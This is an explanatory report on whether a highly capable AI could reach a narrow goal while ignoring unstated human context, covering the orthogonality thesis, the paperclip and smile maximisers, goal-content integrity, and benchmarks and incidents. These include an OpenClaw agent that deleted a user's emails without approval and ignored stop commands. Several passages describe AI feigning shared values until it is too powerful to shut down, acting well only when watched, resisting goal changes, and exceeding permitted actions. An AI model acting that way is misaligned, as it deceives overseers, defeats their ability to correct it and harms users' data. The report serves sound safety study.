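# Whether a highly capable AI could pursue a narrow goal while ignoring the context humans take for granted

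## What it means for a capable system to ignore context

A recurring warning about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is that a system could be very good at reaching a goal but take no account of what its makers left unsaid. This background context consists of the facts, purposes and limits that a person assumes anyone would respect, and even a trivial task has a lot of it. Suppose a woman tells a software assistant to clear her inbox. She does not add that it should keep the letter from the tax office, the contract she has yet to sign, anything still waiting for a reply, and the photographs that exist nowhere else. She does not mention that she wants to be able to recover whatever it deletes, or that her other folders and her husband's account on the same computer are off limits. It does not occur to her to forbid the assistant to clear messages by answering them in her name, forward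 her letters to a stranger for sorting, buy a mail-management service with her card, or block all her correspondents to keep the inbox empty. She also assumes that it will stop when she tells it to.

Some writers on AI risk argue that a highly capable AI could break all twelve of these limits while doing an excellent job of emptying the inbox, and that a more capable system would simply break them more effectively. Their critics reply that behaving this way would show that the system was not highly capable.

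In *What to Do with the Singularity Paradox?* (2012), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy gave the puzzle an early name and summarised his colleagues' fear: "Superintelligent machines are feared to be too dumb to possess commonsense." His example is a superintelligent machine ordered to "make all people happy". Any human knows roughly what the order means (health, wealth, loving relationships and so on). The machine might instead kill everyone, since no unhappy people would then remain, or lobotomise everyone, surgically fix permanent smiles on their faces, or give them a daily cocktail of drugs. It would pick whichever method was fastest or needed the fewest resources. Yampolskiy concludes that such a machine "clearly lacks commonsense". That conclusion is contentious, because the machine in his example could know exactly what people meant.

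### Goals, objectives and the orthogonality thesis

A system pursues a final goal for its own sake, and an instrumental goal only because it serves a final goal. The difference matters most when a plan starts to go wrong. The owner of the inbox wants it empty so that she can find her mail, and she would drop the idea if emptying it meant destroying her mail. An assistant whose final goal was to help her would drop it too. A system whose final goal was an empty inbox would carry on, because it had no further purpose in emptying it.

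Many authors use "objective" to mean "goal", but it helps to distinguish the two. An objective is the quantity or standard that developers build or train a system to score well on. Developers who chose the objective may still be wrong about the system's goal. For example, a company might train a mail assistant by rewarding it for every message it files within a minute. The trained assistant might then pursue prompt filing, or the approval of whoever gives the reward, or nothing that fits a short description.

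Theorists often write preferences down as a utility function, a rule *U* that gives every outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. An agent that maximises expected utility ranks each possible action *a* by

$$EU(a) = \sum_{o} P(o \mid a)\,U(o)$$

where *P(o | a)* is the probability, on the agent's information, that the action leads to outcome *o*. What the agent believes about the world enters through *P*, and what it wants enters through *U*. Language models contain no such function written out, and how well the formula describes their behaviour is a separate question. Its use here is that it gives two distinct places where a piece of context can go missing.

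The best-known claim about how belief and desire relate in machines is the orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). It holds that "more or less any level of intelligence" can in principle be combined with "more or less any final goal". By intelligence, Bostrom means "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". He avoids the word "rationality" because some philosophers mean more by it. Derek Parfit, for instance, imagined a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way except for those that will fall on a Tuesday. Bostrom accepts that Parfit may call this man irrational, but holds that he might still plan superbly. Bostrom's deliberately odd examples of final goals include counting the grains of sand on Boracay, calculating the decimals of pi, and maximising the number of paperclips, the last of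 which became the field's standard thought experiment.

The words "more or less" allow for a few exceptions. A very simple system may have no room for complicated goals, and an intelligent mind that urgently wants to become stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Bostrom adds a larger restriction in a footnote, which says that the thesis concerns logical possibility and does not imply that anyone could easily give a superintelligent agent a goal of their choosing. The thesis therefore implies that a brilliant AI ruthlessly bent on emptying an inbox could exist, but it gives no evidence about whether the methods companies actually use would tend to produce one. Bostrom also claims that an AI with a simple goal like counting sand would be easier to create than one with human-like values, but that is an engineering claim and needs separate evidence.

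### Instructions and objectives

A system told to "clear my inbox" has to interpret the instruction, and it will do this better if it understands the speaker better. Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?* describes an early attempt to automate such interpretation, a command on the Symbolics Lisp Machine called DWIM ("Do What I Mean"). After an error, the programmer could type DWIM and the machine would try to work out what she had intended, with surprising success.

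An objective determines, through code or training, what counts as doing well, and the system need not interpret it. If developers reward a mail assistant for the number of messages it removes, the assistant may later learn that they cared about their customers' convenience. Learning this does not change the reward, and whether it changes the assistant's behaviour depends on how training has already shaped the assistant.

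Popular versions of the warning tend to confuse giving a machine an instruction with giving it an objective. Yampolskiy's scientists order their machine to make people happy, an instruction it could interpret well or badly. A few lines later, the machine is searching for the easiest way to satisfy the words, as if someone had installed them as its objective. *Alignment is proven tractable*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reproduces a passage on King Midas that makes a similar shift, from Midas getting exactly what he asked for to a moral about the objectives people build into machines. Bostrom's sand-counter avoids this ambiguity because he stipulates the machine's goal and nobody gives it an order.

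A present-day assistant's behavior depends on both the owner's request and the earlier training that determines how it responds to instructions. So when an assistant deletes the tax letter, it may have misread the request, or it may have understood the request but care about something else because of its training.

### Three ways to ignore context

"Ignoring context" can describe three different conditions, which the inbox example can illustrate in turn. This report uses the division to sort the arguments of the parties to the dispute, who do not use it themselves.

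A system may *lack* context. The assistant started this morning and has no information showing that an attachment named "scan_0412" is the only copy of a birth certificate. In the formula above, *P* is wrong because the assistant assigns a low probability to an outcome that is certain. More information would fix the problem.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured something close to this in *AM-Bench*. They gave AI agents several versions of 48 computer tasks, using five models in each of four harnesses (the software that feeds a model its information and runs its tools). When everything was spelled out, 98.7% of runs kept to the restrictions on the task. When the restrictions were left unstated, 77.5% of runs still finished the work, about as many as before, but only 4.7% kept to the restrictions, and no run did both. This is weak evidence of indifference, because the scoring held agents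 to rules they had never seen, and an agent can't be blamed for breaking an access rule it had no way to guess. A careful person might have suspected some of the rules, but the score does not separate those from the rest. The agents could also have asked, but they rarely did so when the restrictions were unclear.

In another condition, *not applying* context, the system has the relevant knowledge but does not use it in the decision. If asked whether people should keep letters from the tax office, the assistant will correctly say that they should and for how many years, but it does not use that knowledge while deleting everything older than six months. How a reasoner can find the relevant knowledge without checking everything it knows is an old problem in AI, called the frame problem.

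In *Implicit Intelligence*, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026), researchers at the data company Labelbox, tested whether AI models meet requirements that "users expect but never explicitly state". One of their examples is a request to delete old documents to free up space, which any reasonable person would take to exclude active projects and files with no backup. They ran 16 models through 205 simulated situations on a phone, and the best model met every requirement in 48.3% of them. That rate doesn't show how models perform in everyday use, because the researchers kept a situation only if at least one leading model failed it and at least one passed. In 156 runs, the agent partly failed even though it could have discovered what it needed, often because it acted on what it first saw and never looked further. Such an agent might not know that a file has no backup because it did not apply the general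 rule of checking for one before deleting. In a run that went better, the user wanted to share a colleague's earphones, one each, to listen to a podcast. The model worked out unprompted that each listener would otherwise hear only one channel, and it switched the sound to mono.

It can be hard to tell from the outside whether a system lacked a piece of context or had it and did not apply it. Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, asked OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, to suggest which messages in her inbox to archive or delete, and told it not to act until she approved. It trashed and archived hundreds of messages. *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* (Tom's Hardware) explains that an agent has a limited window for its working material, and that when a large inbox fills the window, the software compresses the earlier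 contents and loses detail. Yue believed this step had dropped her instruction. If so, the agent no longer had the instruction when it acted. Yet when she asked afterwards whether it remembered the rule, it answered, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it," according to *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails* (Hindustan Times). Her question had just restated the rule, so the answer is poor evidence of whether the agent had it while deleting. Compression also does not obviously explain why the agent continued after she had twice told it to stop.

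The last condition is *not weighing* context. Here the assistant could recite all twelve limits, and it correctly predicts that its plan will destroy the tax letter and distress the owner. Those predictions affect its choice only where her distress might keep it from emptying the inbox. In the formula, *P* is accurate and the problem is in *U*. If *U* depends only on the number of messages left in the inbox, it has the same value whether the letter is safe in a folder or permanently deleted. Telling the assistant more about the context would not help, because it already has that information.

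People can also ignore context on purpose. When they exploit a loophole, they do what someone said instead of what the person wanted. *Loopholes*, a paper on intentional misunderstanding, stresses how much this requires them to understand both other people's goals and the ambiguity in their words. A teenager who is told to put the phone down, and who lays it on the table and keeps scrolling, has understood the parent. The parallel is limited because the teenager has ordinary human wishes that compete with the parent's, while the machine in the warning may have no such wishes, only a goal that doesn't include what people want.

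### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement arises because critics and defenders of the warning address different conditions. Critics often deny that a superintelligent system could be *lacking* context, since a machine able to outwit humanity would surely know that people do not want lobotomies. Defenders mostly agree that the machine would know this, but say the knowledge would not change its behavior, which is a claim about *not weighing* context. Both can be right. Yampolskiy's phrase "too dumb" can add to the confusion because it describes as ignorance what may be indifference. In their best arguments, however, critics go further and deny that a system could be both so capable and so indifferent.

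The view under attack holds that an AI could understand the background context in full and not be guided by it, because what a system understands does not settle what it pursues. Three lines of criticism oppose it:

- Such an AI would contradict itself, since it would recognise that its plan defeats the purpose behind its own goal and would carry the plan out anyway.
- General intelligence, meaning cognitive ability across all the domains in which humans have it, brings common sense and values with it, so that a system able to do everything else would also grasp and respect what people leave unsaid.
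- The argument for the danger relies on two meanings of intelligence, using mere skill at reaching given goals to show that any goal is possible, and the broader human kind to show that the machine would be powerful enough to threaten anyone.

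## The thought experiments and what each one assumes

Most of the dispute concerns a handful of thought experiments about imaginary machines. They differ in how the machine got its goal, what it knows about its makers' wishes, and why that knowledge does not stop it. Retellings tend to omit these details, so an objection that works against a retelling may not work against the original.

### Two paperclip maximisers

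Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, imagines a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It resists every attempt to change that goal, and it turns first the Earth and then growing regions of space into paperclip factories. Bostrom suggests this could happen because a well-meaning team of programmers made a big mistake in designing its goal system, though he does not say what the mistake was. He does not think a superintelligence would be bad at understanding people, since the same paper proposes asking one to work out the real intention behind a request, so that clumsy wording would do less harm. But a machine that only wanted to make paperclips would have no reason to help in this way, so Bostrom treats the choice of the top goal as the decision on which everything else depends.

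Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), mentioned a paperclip-making AI on a mailing list in March 2003, a few months before Bostrom presented his paper. He later explained that he had meant something different. According to the LessWrong forum's encyclopedia entry *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly “Paperclip maximizer”)*, the makers in his version gave the AI a goal other than making paperclips, but its internal processes settled on one that looks arbitrary to humans. The "paperclips" were molecular squiggles of roughly that shape, which is why the entry was renamed.

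Researchers call the kind of error in Bostrom's thought experiment a failure of outer alignment, meaning that the makers specify the wrong goal. Yudkowsky's thought experiment involves a failure of inner alignment, in which the machine acquires a different goal from the one its makers specified. A more careful specification might have prevented the first failure but would not have been enough to prevent the second.

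### Goals that people specify

The Outcome Pump in Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* is a pure case of a badly specified goal, because the device has no mind. It contains a tiny time machine that resets time until a chosen outcome occurs. It does not take instructions in English, but it has scanners and can match patterns. In the story, your elderly mother is trapped in a burning building and you are outside in a wheelchair. You hold up a photograph of her head and shoulders, have the Pump select the body attached to them, and make a reset less likely the further she gets from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air. The Pump also has an Emergency Regret Button and is set to make any future in which you press it extremely unlikely, but a burning beam kills you before you can reach it.

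Yudkowsky explains the mechanism with a coin. If the Pump resets 99% of the futures in which it lands heads and 1% of those in which it lands tails, even odds become 99 to 1 in favour of tails. In general, an outcome *o* with ordinary probability *P(o)* and reset probability *r(o)* ends up with the probability

$$P'(o) = \frac{P(o)\,(1 - r(o))}{\sum_{o'} P(o')\,(1 - r(o'))}$$

As the formula shows, the story assumes, without saying so, that either the probability of a reset falls steeply with your mother's distance from the building or an ordinary rescue was almost hopeless. A bad measure does little harm when the machine selects for it only weakly. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, a machine produces money, and a future with ten times as much money is ten times as likely to escape a reset. Suppose distance worked the same way, and the explosion threw your mother four times as far as a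 firefighter would carry her. The explosion would become only four times as likely relative to the rescue, so the rescue would still be more likely unless the explosion had been more than a quarter as likely to begin with.

If the wish forbids explosions, the mother falls from a window and breaks her neck instead. You want her alive, unhurt, not traumatised and not stranded on a desert island, and you would give up the family dog to save her but not another person. Yudkowsky concludes that no wish is safe unless it includes an entire human morality. In May 2024 he added a note complaining that people were citing the story as proof that he had expected superintelligent machines to misunderstand human values. He wrote that the story is about how complex human values are, not about AI, and that this complexity matters for the goals developers must give a machine but not for what the machine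 could predict.

Stuart Armstrong's briefing *AI risk* gives a similarly crude goal to a machine that may understand people perfectly. A spam filter is meant to reduce the spam people receive. If it became powerful enough, it could have all spammers killed, shut down the internet, or kill everyone. Armstrong allows that the filter may fully understand that its programmers implicitly meant "don't kill everyone in the world". This is a clear case of what the previous section called *not weighing* context, because the filter's goal contains only what the programmers wrote down and so gives it no motive to act on what they meant.

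The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines a superintelligent climate control system that is given the job of returning carbon dioxide to preindustrial levels and "believes the solution is to reduce the human population to zero". Melanie Mitchell quotes the example in *We shouldn’t be scared by ‘Superintelligent AI’* and rejects it, arguing that general intelligence cannot exist without common sense. In the lines she quotes, Russell does not specify what the system knows about its makers. "Believes" could suggest that it misunderstood what they wanted. But Mitchell also quotes his warning about what happens "if we insert the wrong objective into the machine", in which case the makers made the mistake.

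Machines that maximise happiness come in many versions, because their authors define happiness differently. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, a chapter from MIRI, try several definitions on a machine with vast power to reach its goals:

- If the programmers define human pleasure by its neurobiology, as a "gloss" that certain brain regions add to sensations, the machine could use drugs or surgery to add as much gloss as possible to everything people feel. It could also restructure their brains so that lying motionless on the ground felt best of all.
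- If they define pleasure as any reward signal, the machine does not need humans. It could build trillions of tiny minds and turn each one's signal up to the maximum.
- If they ask for satisfied desires, the machine runs into the fact that people's desires conflict, both with other people's and with each other. Rewiring everyone to want only to lie on the ground may be easier than building a world that suits people as they are.

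Armstrong also describes a machine that measures happiness by survey and publicly executes anyone who reports being unhappy. Bostrom calls this type of failure "perverse instantiation." The philosopher John Danaher explains in an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies that the programmers choose a final goal that seems benign but fail to anticipate all the ways of achieving it. The outcome is perverse only by human standards, since the machine has done exactly what its goal requires.

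### Goals that a machine learns

The thought experiment of a galaxy tiled with smiling faces began as a criticism of a real proposal. In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard suggested training simple machines to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language, then hard-wiring what they had learned into more intelligent machines as innate values. Yudkowsky asked whether a network trained on smiling faces would also accept a tiny picture of a smiley. If it did, a superintelligence hard-wired to that network might fill the galaxy with molecular smileys. Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, objected that the scenario contradicts itself, because the machine is intelligent enough to control the galaxy but not to tell a smiley from a human face.

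In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky (2008) responded that a set of examples leaves open many possible rules for classifying new cases. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are $2^{65536}$ possible images and $2^{2^{65536}}$ ways of dividing them into smiles and everything else. Suppose the training set labels three smiles as positive and a mixture of frowns, cats, a boat and a car as negative. Rules that include molecular smileys and rules that exclude them both fit these examples, because the training set contains no molecular smileys. Which rule the machine learns depends on how it generalises. The right answer seems obvious to Hibbard because he knows what he wants the category for. Someone sorting artworks might count a painted smile, such as the Mona Lisa's, as a smile.

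Hibbard could still be right that a good enough classifier would reject the smileys, so Yudkowsky also supposes that the learned category exactly matches the human facial expressions Hibbard would call smiles. While the machine is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing its programmers, so it appears to work. Once it has its own nanotechnology, it can wire people's faces into permanent smiles and start making copies. Hibbard's objection does not apply to this version, because the machine misclassifies nothing. Hibbard had revised his proposal in 2004 so that people's expressions of agreement would reinforce the definition of happiness. Yudkowsky replied that the machine would then mass-produce whatever it had learned to classify as agreement.

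### The Golem Genie

In Muehlhauser and Helm's best-known scenario, the Golem Genie, an unstoppable genie announces that it will return in fifty years, when you must give it a consistent set of moral principles to enforce throughout the universe. If you have none ready, it will adopt the first logically coherent moral theory that anyone states to it. It will never change the theory it is given. The name comes from the golem of Jewish folklore, which in some stories does exactly as told. In one story they mention, the golem polishes a dish until it is as thin as paper.

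They expect the genie to produce bad outcomes under every existing moral theory because of two of its properties. Its *superpower* lets it reach its goals by efficient methods that nobody anticipated. Its *literalness* means that it "recognizes only precise specifications of rules and values", so it violates what people would call common sense.

The table sets out what each scenario assumes and marks the points that its author leaves open.

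| Scenario | How the goal got in | What the machine knows of its makers' wishes | Why this does not stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paperclips (design error) | Programmers made a mistake in the goal system | Not stated, but a superintelligence could work out people's intentions | Paperclips are its only goal, and it resists any change |
| Paperclips (inner failure) | Makers gave it another goal, and its internal processes settled on this one | Not stated | The goal it acquired does not include their wishes |
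| Outcome Pump | The user set a measure of distance | Nothing, as it has no mind | It has no knowledge to act on |
| Happiness maximiser | Programmers wrote a definition of pleasure or satisfied desire into the goal system | Not stated, though it knows human brains in detail | Its goal counts the defined state, however it comes about |
| Smiling faces | Makers hard-wired a category learned from examples | Enough to please them while it is weak | The category decides what counts, whatever they meant by it |
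| Golem Genie | Someone supplied a moral theory | Only what they specify precisely | It does not recognise anything else |
| Spam filter | Programmers wrote in the task | Possibly everything | It has no motive to follow the spirit of the task |
| Climate controller | People inserted an objective | Not stated | Not stated, but the objective apparently covers only carbon dioxide |

### Obeying an order and maximising an objective

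In the popular version of the paperclip thought experiment, a man asks a highly intelligent machine for some paperclips, and it takes his request so literally that it destroys the world. The story assumes that the machine is trying to do what he asked but lacks an understanding of requests that most children have. There are good objections to this story, since a machine intelligent enough to overpower humanity would know roughly how many paperclips he wanted. The man could also have named a number, or the machine could have asked for one.

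In the technical version, a machine maximises a flawed objective without needing an order from anyone. Its goal did not come from the man's request, so knowing how many paperclips he wanted would not change its plans, even if he told it the number himself. It might ask him questions, but only if the answers would help it make paperclips.

Objections to the popular version therefore often do not apply to the technical one. Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, discusses Muehlhauser's scenario in which a superintelligence programmed to maximise human happiness rewires people to be happiest sitting quietly in jars. Loosemore finds it absurd that a superintelligent machine would believe that benevolence might mean forcing people into something violently against their will. The technical version does not require that belief, because the machine could know that the plan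 was not benevolent and carry it out anyway. Loosemore also argues that such a machine would detect a contradiction in its own design, and this argument does address the technical version.

The misreading comes partly from how the thought experiments are written. Muehlhauser introduces the people in jars by imagining a machine "successfully designed with motivations of benevolence", which suggests that the machine means well but has made a mistake. The Golem Genie is more misleading because its literalness is a limit on what it can recognise. A reader who takes it as a model of AI could reasonably conclude that a more intelligent genie would be safe. Yet the same chapter explains in a footnote that its subject is a future AI with a utility function. Such a machine could recognise every nuance of human speech and still give those nuances no value.

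*AI risk* also mixes the two versions. It warns that an AI would probably not interpret ambiguous goals safely, then says the AI might understand perfectly what its programmers meant. When Yudkowsky retold the smiling faces story for Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), he summed up the problem as "we get what we programmed, but not necessarily what we wanted". But the machine in that story learns its goal from labelled examples of happy people, and no programmer writes the goal down. In a LessWrong discussion of *Draft of Muehlhauser & Helm, ‘The Singularity and Machine Ethics’*, a commenter likewise took the lesson to be that an AI optimises for "what you tell it to optimize for", which could describe either version.

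### Possibility and likelihood

Danaher likes the Golem Genie but argues, in another essay for the IEET, that it is not enough by itself, because a thought experiment's intuitive appeal can encourage sloppy reasoning. He reconstructs the argument that he thinks it is meant to support:

1. If something vastly more powerful than humans has goals that undermine theirs, doom is likely to follow.
2. Any superintelligent machine that people create is likely to be vastly more powerful than they are.
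3. Any such machine is likely to have goals that undermine theirs.
4. So if people create one, doom is likely to follow.

Danaher finds the first premise relatively uncontroversial. The genie story offers no evidence for the second or third, because it stipulates a genie with enormous power and a bad moral theory. Danaher adds that these two premises assume engineers can build a machine's goals separately from its means of acting on them, which is open to question in practice.

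A thought experiment can show what would follow if its assumptions held. If a machine's only goal is to maximise the number of smiling human faces, and wiring faces into place produces more of them than making people happy, it will wire faces into place. This is a counterexample to the claim that sufficient intelligence makes any machine safe, but only if such a machine is possible, and the story does not prove that it is. One can also write a story about a mathematician who discovers the largest prime number, although there is no such number. Critics who think the idea of a smile maximiser is self-contradictory are making a similar objection, and repeating the story does not answer it.

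None of the stories can show how likely such a machine is. Their goals are illustrative, and the LessWrong entry explains that paperclips were chosen partly because anyone is very unlikely to build an AI to make them. The objection that nobody would build a paperclip maximiser therefore proves little, since many other goals could be just as dangerous. Armstrong admits that AI might never become so powerful, and that a powerful AI might not be dangerous. He argues that the probabilities are too high to dismiss, but a story about a spam filter cannot show what they are. They depend on facts about engineering, such as whether developers give powerful systems a single fixed objective, and whether anyone would notice the fault in a smile maximiser while it was still weak enough to correct.

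## The view that an AI could understand the context and not be guided by it

Defenders of the warning agree with their critics that a superintelligent machine would know what its makers meant, but they deny that this knowledge would make it safe.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) imagines a programmer who wants an AI to promote human happiness. He has to express this goal as a utility function, but no programming language has a built-in term for happiness, so he has to write down something else that he hopes will amount to the same thing. In one of Bostrom's examples, which Danaher describes in his essay for the IEET, the resulting machine puts electrodes in people's pleasure centres.

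One objection is that any superintelligence would realise nobody wanted to be made happy with electrodes. Bostrom accepts the point: "The AI may indeed understand that this is not what we meant." But he says that the machine's final goal is to make us happy, not to do what the programmers intended, so their intentions matter to it only as a means. This reply works only if "make us happy" is shorthand for whatever the code counts as happiness. If the goal were happiness in the ordinary sense, and electrodes did not provide it, the electrodes would fail by the machine's own standard.

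Knowing what the programmers meant could help the machine deceive them. Bostrom suggests that it might pretend to care about their intentions until it was too powerful for them to shut down or change. Danaher warns that the assumptions behind this suggestion carry "significant epistemic costs". A machine that shared its makers' values and one that was only pretending to could behave identically in every test, so anyone who takes this possibility seriously cannot rely on testing, the most obvious way to find out whether a machine is safe.

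### Why knowledge might not motivate

In his 2012 paper, Bostrom compares his position to David Hume's theory that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire. If Hume was right, a machine could learn every fact about what people want and still have no motive to provide it. His position does not depend on this theory, however. Even if some beliefs do motivate by themselves, a machine might have a desire strong enough to override them, or it might become extremely intelligent without forming those beliefs. It might also be so alien that nothing in it corresponded to what we call beliefs and desires.

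Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, make a related point in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, with a fable about intelligent birds that evolved to feel that a nest is correct only if it holds a prime number of stones. In *Orthogonality*, part of the book's online supplement, one bird says that "thirteen is correct" is a true answer to a question that birds are born to ask. Aliens who pursue something else are not disagreeing with the birds about thirteen. Similarly, a machine could agree with everything people say about kindness and have no tendency to be kind. More intelligence would not change this, because the machine would not be making a factual error.

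### The genie knows, but doesn't care

Rob Bensinger's essay *The genie knows, but doesn't care* (2013) is the fullest statement of the argument. It responds to several critics, including Loosemore, who holds that such a machine would contradict itself. The essay begins with a man who wishes for a superintelligence to fulfil his values and ends up in a heap of ashes. He reasons that this cannot have happened, because a superintelligence could not have been too stupid to understand him or too weak to comply, and nobody had made it hate him. He overlooks the possibility that it understood him and did not care what he meant.

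Bensinger first separates a machine's map of the world from its goals. A superintelligence's map would include an accurate description of human values, but that does not make them the machine's values. A good poker player may know exactly which card her opponent hopes for and use that knowledge to beat him. In the expected utility formula, what people want is one more fact about the world, which enters through the probabilities, *P*. It affects the utility function, *U*, only if something in the machine's design or training makes it do so.

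The natural response is to include the intended meaning in the goal. Bensinger quotes someone who suggests programming the AI to "make paperclips in the way that I mean". He replies that somebody has to build this goal too. Typing the phrase isn't enough, because a machine that does not yet follow people's meaning has no reason to follow the meaning of *that* sentence. The programmer needs code that identifies what he means and makes the machine act on it.

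Bensinger assumes that programmers will first write a "seed AI", a fairly modest program that improves itself until it becomes superintelligent. The superintelligent AI could explain what its programmers meant better than they could, but it does not yet exist when they write the seed's goal. By the time it does, it is already acting on a goal written by people who understood much less. It may know that they would have written a different goal if they had foreseen the result, but knowing this gives it no reason to change course unless they made it care about their intentions.

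Bensinger says that if programmers wanted the seed to replace its goal once it was wise enough to find a better one, they would have to code that instruction too, and would need some test of what counts as better. Suppose a company programs its mail assistant to eventually adopt whatever goal its customers endorse, and defines endorsement as pressing a green button. A much more capable assistant might then adopt the goal of getting the button pressed.

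### "Do what I mean" as a design

Bensinger distinguishes three ways to build a machine that serves human preferences. Programmers could write the preferences in themselves. They could build a machine that works out what people prefer and then acts on it. Or they could build one that follows the real meaning of instructions, and instruct it to satisfy their preferences. The last design seems the easiest because it leaves the hard work to the machine, but he lists seven difficulties with it. Four of them matter most here:

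- The seed has to start following people's meaning before it is sophisticated enough to grasp what that involves.
- Meaning may not be a single thing that one algorithm could extract. Bensinger says the problem might turn out to be ten thousand different problems.
- Understanding a command does not settle how to carry it out. The owner of the inbox has implicit views about how much risk to her letters is worth an hour saved, and a machine that does not share her values may get this wrong or not care.
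- Nobody can ask a superintelligence for the code needed to build the first one safely.

He accepts that a machine that reliably cared about its programmers' true intentions would be safe, but working out how to build one would amount to solving the original problem. He does not claim that the third design is impossible or that the other two are better.

A commenter on *Superintelligence 12*, an online reading group's guide to Bostrom's chapter, thinks this exaggerates the difficulty. The commenter proposes the goal of making ten paperclips and then doing nothing, without killing people or otherwise disturbing the world, and argues that a machine unable to understand the second half would be no more likely to understand "make ten paperclips". The commenter accepts that the goal would not be written in English, but says that anyone able to specify the first half should be able to specify the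 rest.

This objection is not convincing for a goal written by hand. A crude test for paperclips, such as a piece of wire bent into a certain shape, would still get paperclips made, but a crude test for disturbing the world would permit every disturbance its author forgot. The objection is much stronger if the machine learns both ideas from human language, because the training that teaches it what a paperclip is would probably also teach it what killing is. Even then, someone has to make sure the machine's goal uses both ideas.

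### Why the machine would keep its goal

Bostrom argues that a machine that could rewrite itself to adopt its makers' values would usually have a reason not to, even once it understood them. An agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if it still has them in the future, so it has an instrumental reason to prevent them from changing. He calls this goal-content integrity. It applies only to final goals; an intelligent agent changes its instrumental goals all the time as it learns more.

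The reasoning follows from the definition of a best plan. Let $\pi_U$ be the plan that best serves the agent's present utility function *U*, and $\pi_V$ the plan it would follow if it switched to another function, *V*. Then

$$E[U \mid \pi_U] \ge E[U \mid \pi_V]$$

because no plan does better by *U* than the one that is best by *U*. Suppose a mail assistant loses one point for every message left in an inbox of 5,000. If it keeps this goal, it deletes everything and scores 0. If it adopts the owner's goal, it keeps the 300 messages she needs and scores −300. It correctly predicts that she would prefer the second result, and that it would prefer it too after the change. But it makes the decision before the change, using the goal it has now, and by that goal 0 is better than −300.

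The inequality leaves out how other people react to the agent's goal. Suppose the owner can inspect the assistant's goal and will uninstall the assistant unless the goal changes. Keeping the goal would then leave all 5,000 messages in place, so changing it gives the better score, −300. Bostrom lists several cases in which an agent might change its goals. It might adopt the goal of keeping its promises, and let others verify this, so that they would make deals with it. It might already have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming compassionate. It might also drop part of its utility function if storing that part takes more resources than it is likely to be worth. The owner's threat works only if she can see the assistant's goal. If she can see only what the assistant does, it could keep the 300 messages while she is watching and delete them later.

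People do not seem to guard their final goals this carefully. They convert to new religions, and they have children knowing that this will change what they care about. Bostrom discusses someone who doesn't particularly like children now but expects to love a future child for its own sake. He suggests that she may already want to become a person who loves someone in that way, or may want a role in life that brings the change with it. He also says that people often do not know their final goals, or have goals that conflict. These explanations are plausible, but they limit the argument. Goal integrity gives a clear prediction for an agent with one settled goal that it can represent accurately. Humans, the clearest examples of general intelligence studied so far, do not fit that description well, and a trained AI might not either. The mathematician Olle Häggström has nevertheless used goal integrity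 to answer the charge that the case for AI risk relies on two meanings of intelligence.

### Evolution and birth control

The host of the podcast Clearer Thinking asked Soares why people should not take hope from assistants like ChatGPT and Claude, which mostly try to help. Soares answered with an analogy to human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more copies of their genes. Biologists worked this out, but people who understand it still use birth control, because knowing what natural selection favoured does not make them want it.

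AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* uses food to explain the mechanism. Prehistoric humans who sought out energy-rich food were more likely to survive, but their descendants inherited a taste for sugar rather than a desire for energy as such. For most of history the difference hardly mattered, because sweet food contained energy. Then people learned to make sucralose, which tastes sweet but has no nutritional value. If training works similarly, an AI could acquire motives that produce good results in training but different results once it has new options.

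Many people want children, which suggests that natural selection instilled something close to its "goal". In *A lot of people want kids*, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that hardly anyone tries to have as many as possible. People compete much harder for promotions and Ivy League places than for chances to donate to sperm and egg banks, which have to pay their donors. Most tyrants did not use their power to father thousands of children, and birth rates are falling. This is good evidence that humans do not maximise their number of offspring, but selection may still have partly succeeded, since many people care a great deal about the children they have.

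The analogy is weak in other ways. Evolution has no mind, so a couple using contraception is not disregarding anyone's wishes. Our ancestors also had no concept of genetic fitness while selection was shaping their desires, and selection could hardly have made them want something they could not think about. A language model, by contrast, encounters human wishes and purposes throughout its training, so it might come to be motivated by them directly, though whether this happens is disputed. Developers can also retrain a model that has learned the wrong thing, but only if testing reveals the fault.

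The analogy gives even less support to the idea of an AI with a *narrow* goal. Evolution selected for one thing, but it produced humans, who care about friendship, music, revenge, food and much else. If optimisation affects an AI in a similar way, the AI might have many goals its makers did not intend, rather than only one.

### From possibility to likelihood

Bensinger's argument shows that understanding does not entail caring. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* contrasts this kind of claim with the view that any AI built to make paperclips would reflect on its goal, reject it as stupid and come to value all sapient life. Bensinger's argument is enough to refute that view, but like the thought experiments, it does not show how likely a dangerous AI is. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* complains that people defend the modest claim about possibility, then argue as though they had shown that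 intelligence and motivation are almost unrelated, which makes a hostile AI seem much more likely.

Bensinger gives separate reasons to expect trouble. He says that far more people work on making AI capable than on making it safe. He also says that intelligence is useful for almost any goal while benevolence is useful for very few, so a slightly flawed system would be more likely to keep its intelligence than its benevolence. He adds that developers can improve a system's abilities step by step by testing it against reality, but have no comparable way to improve its answers to ethical dilemmas.

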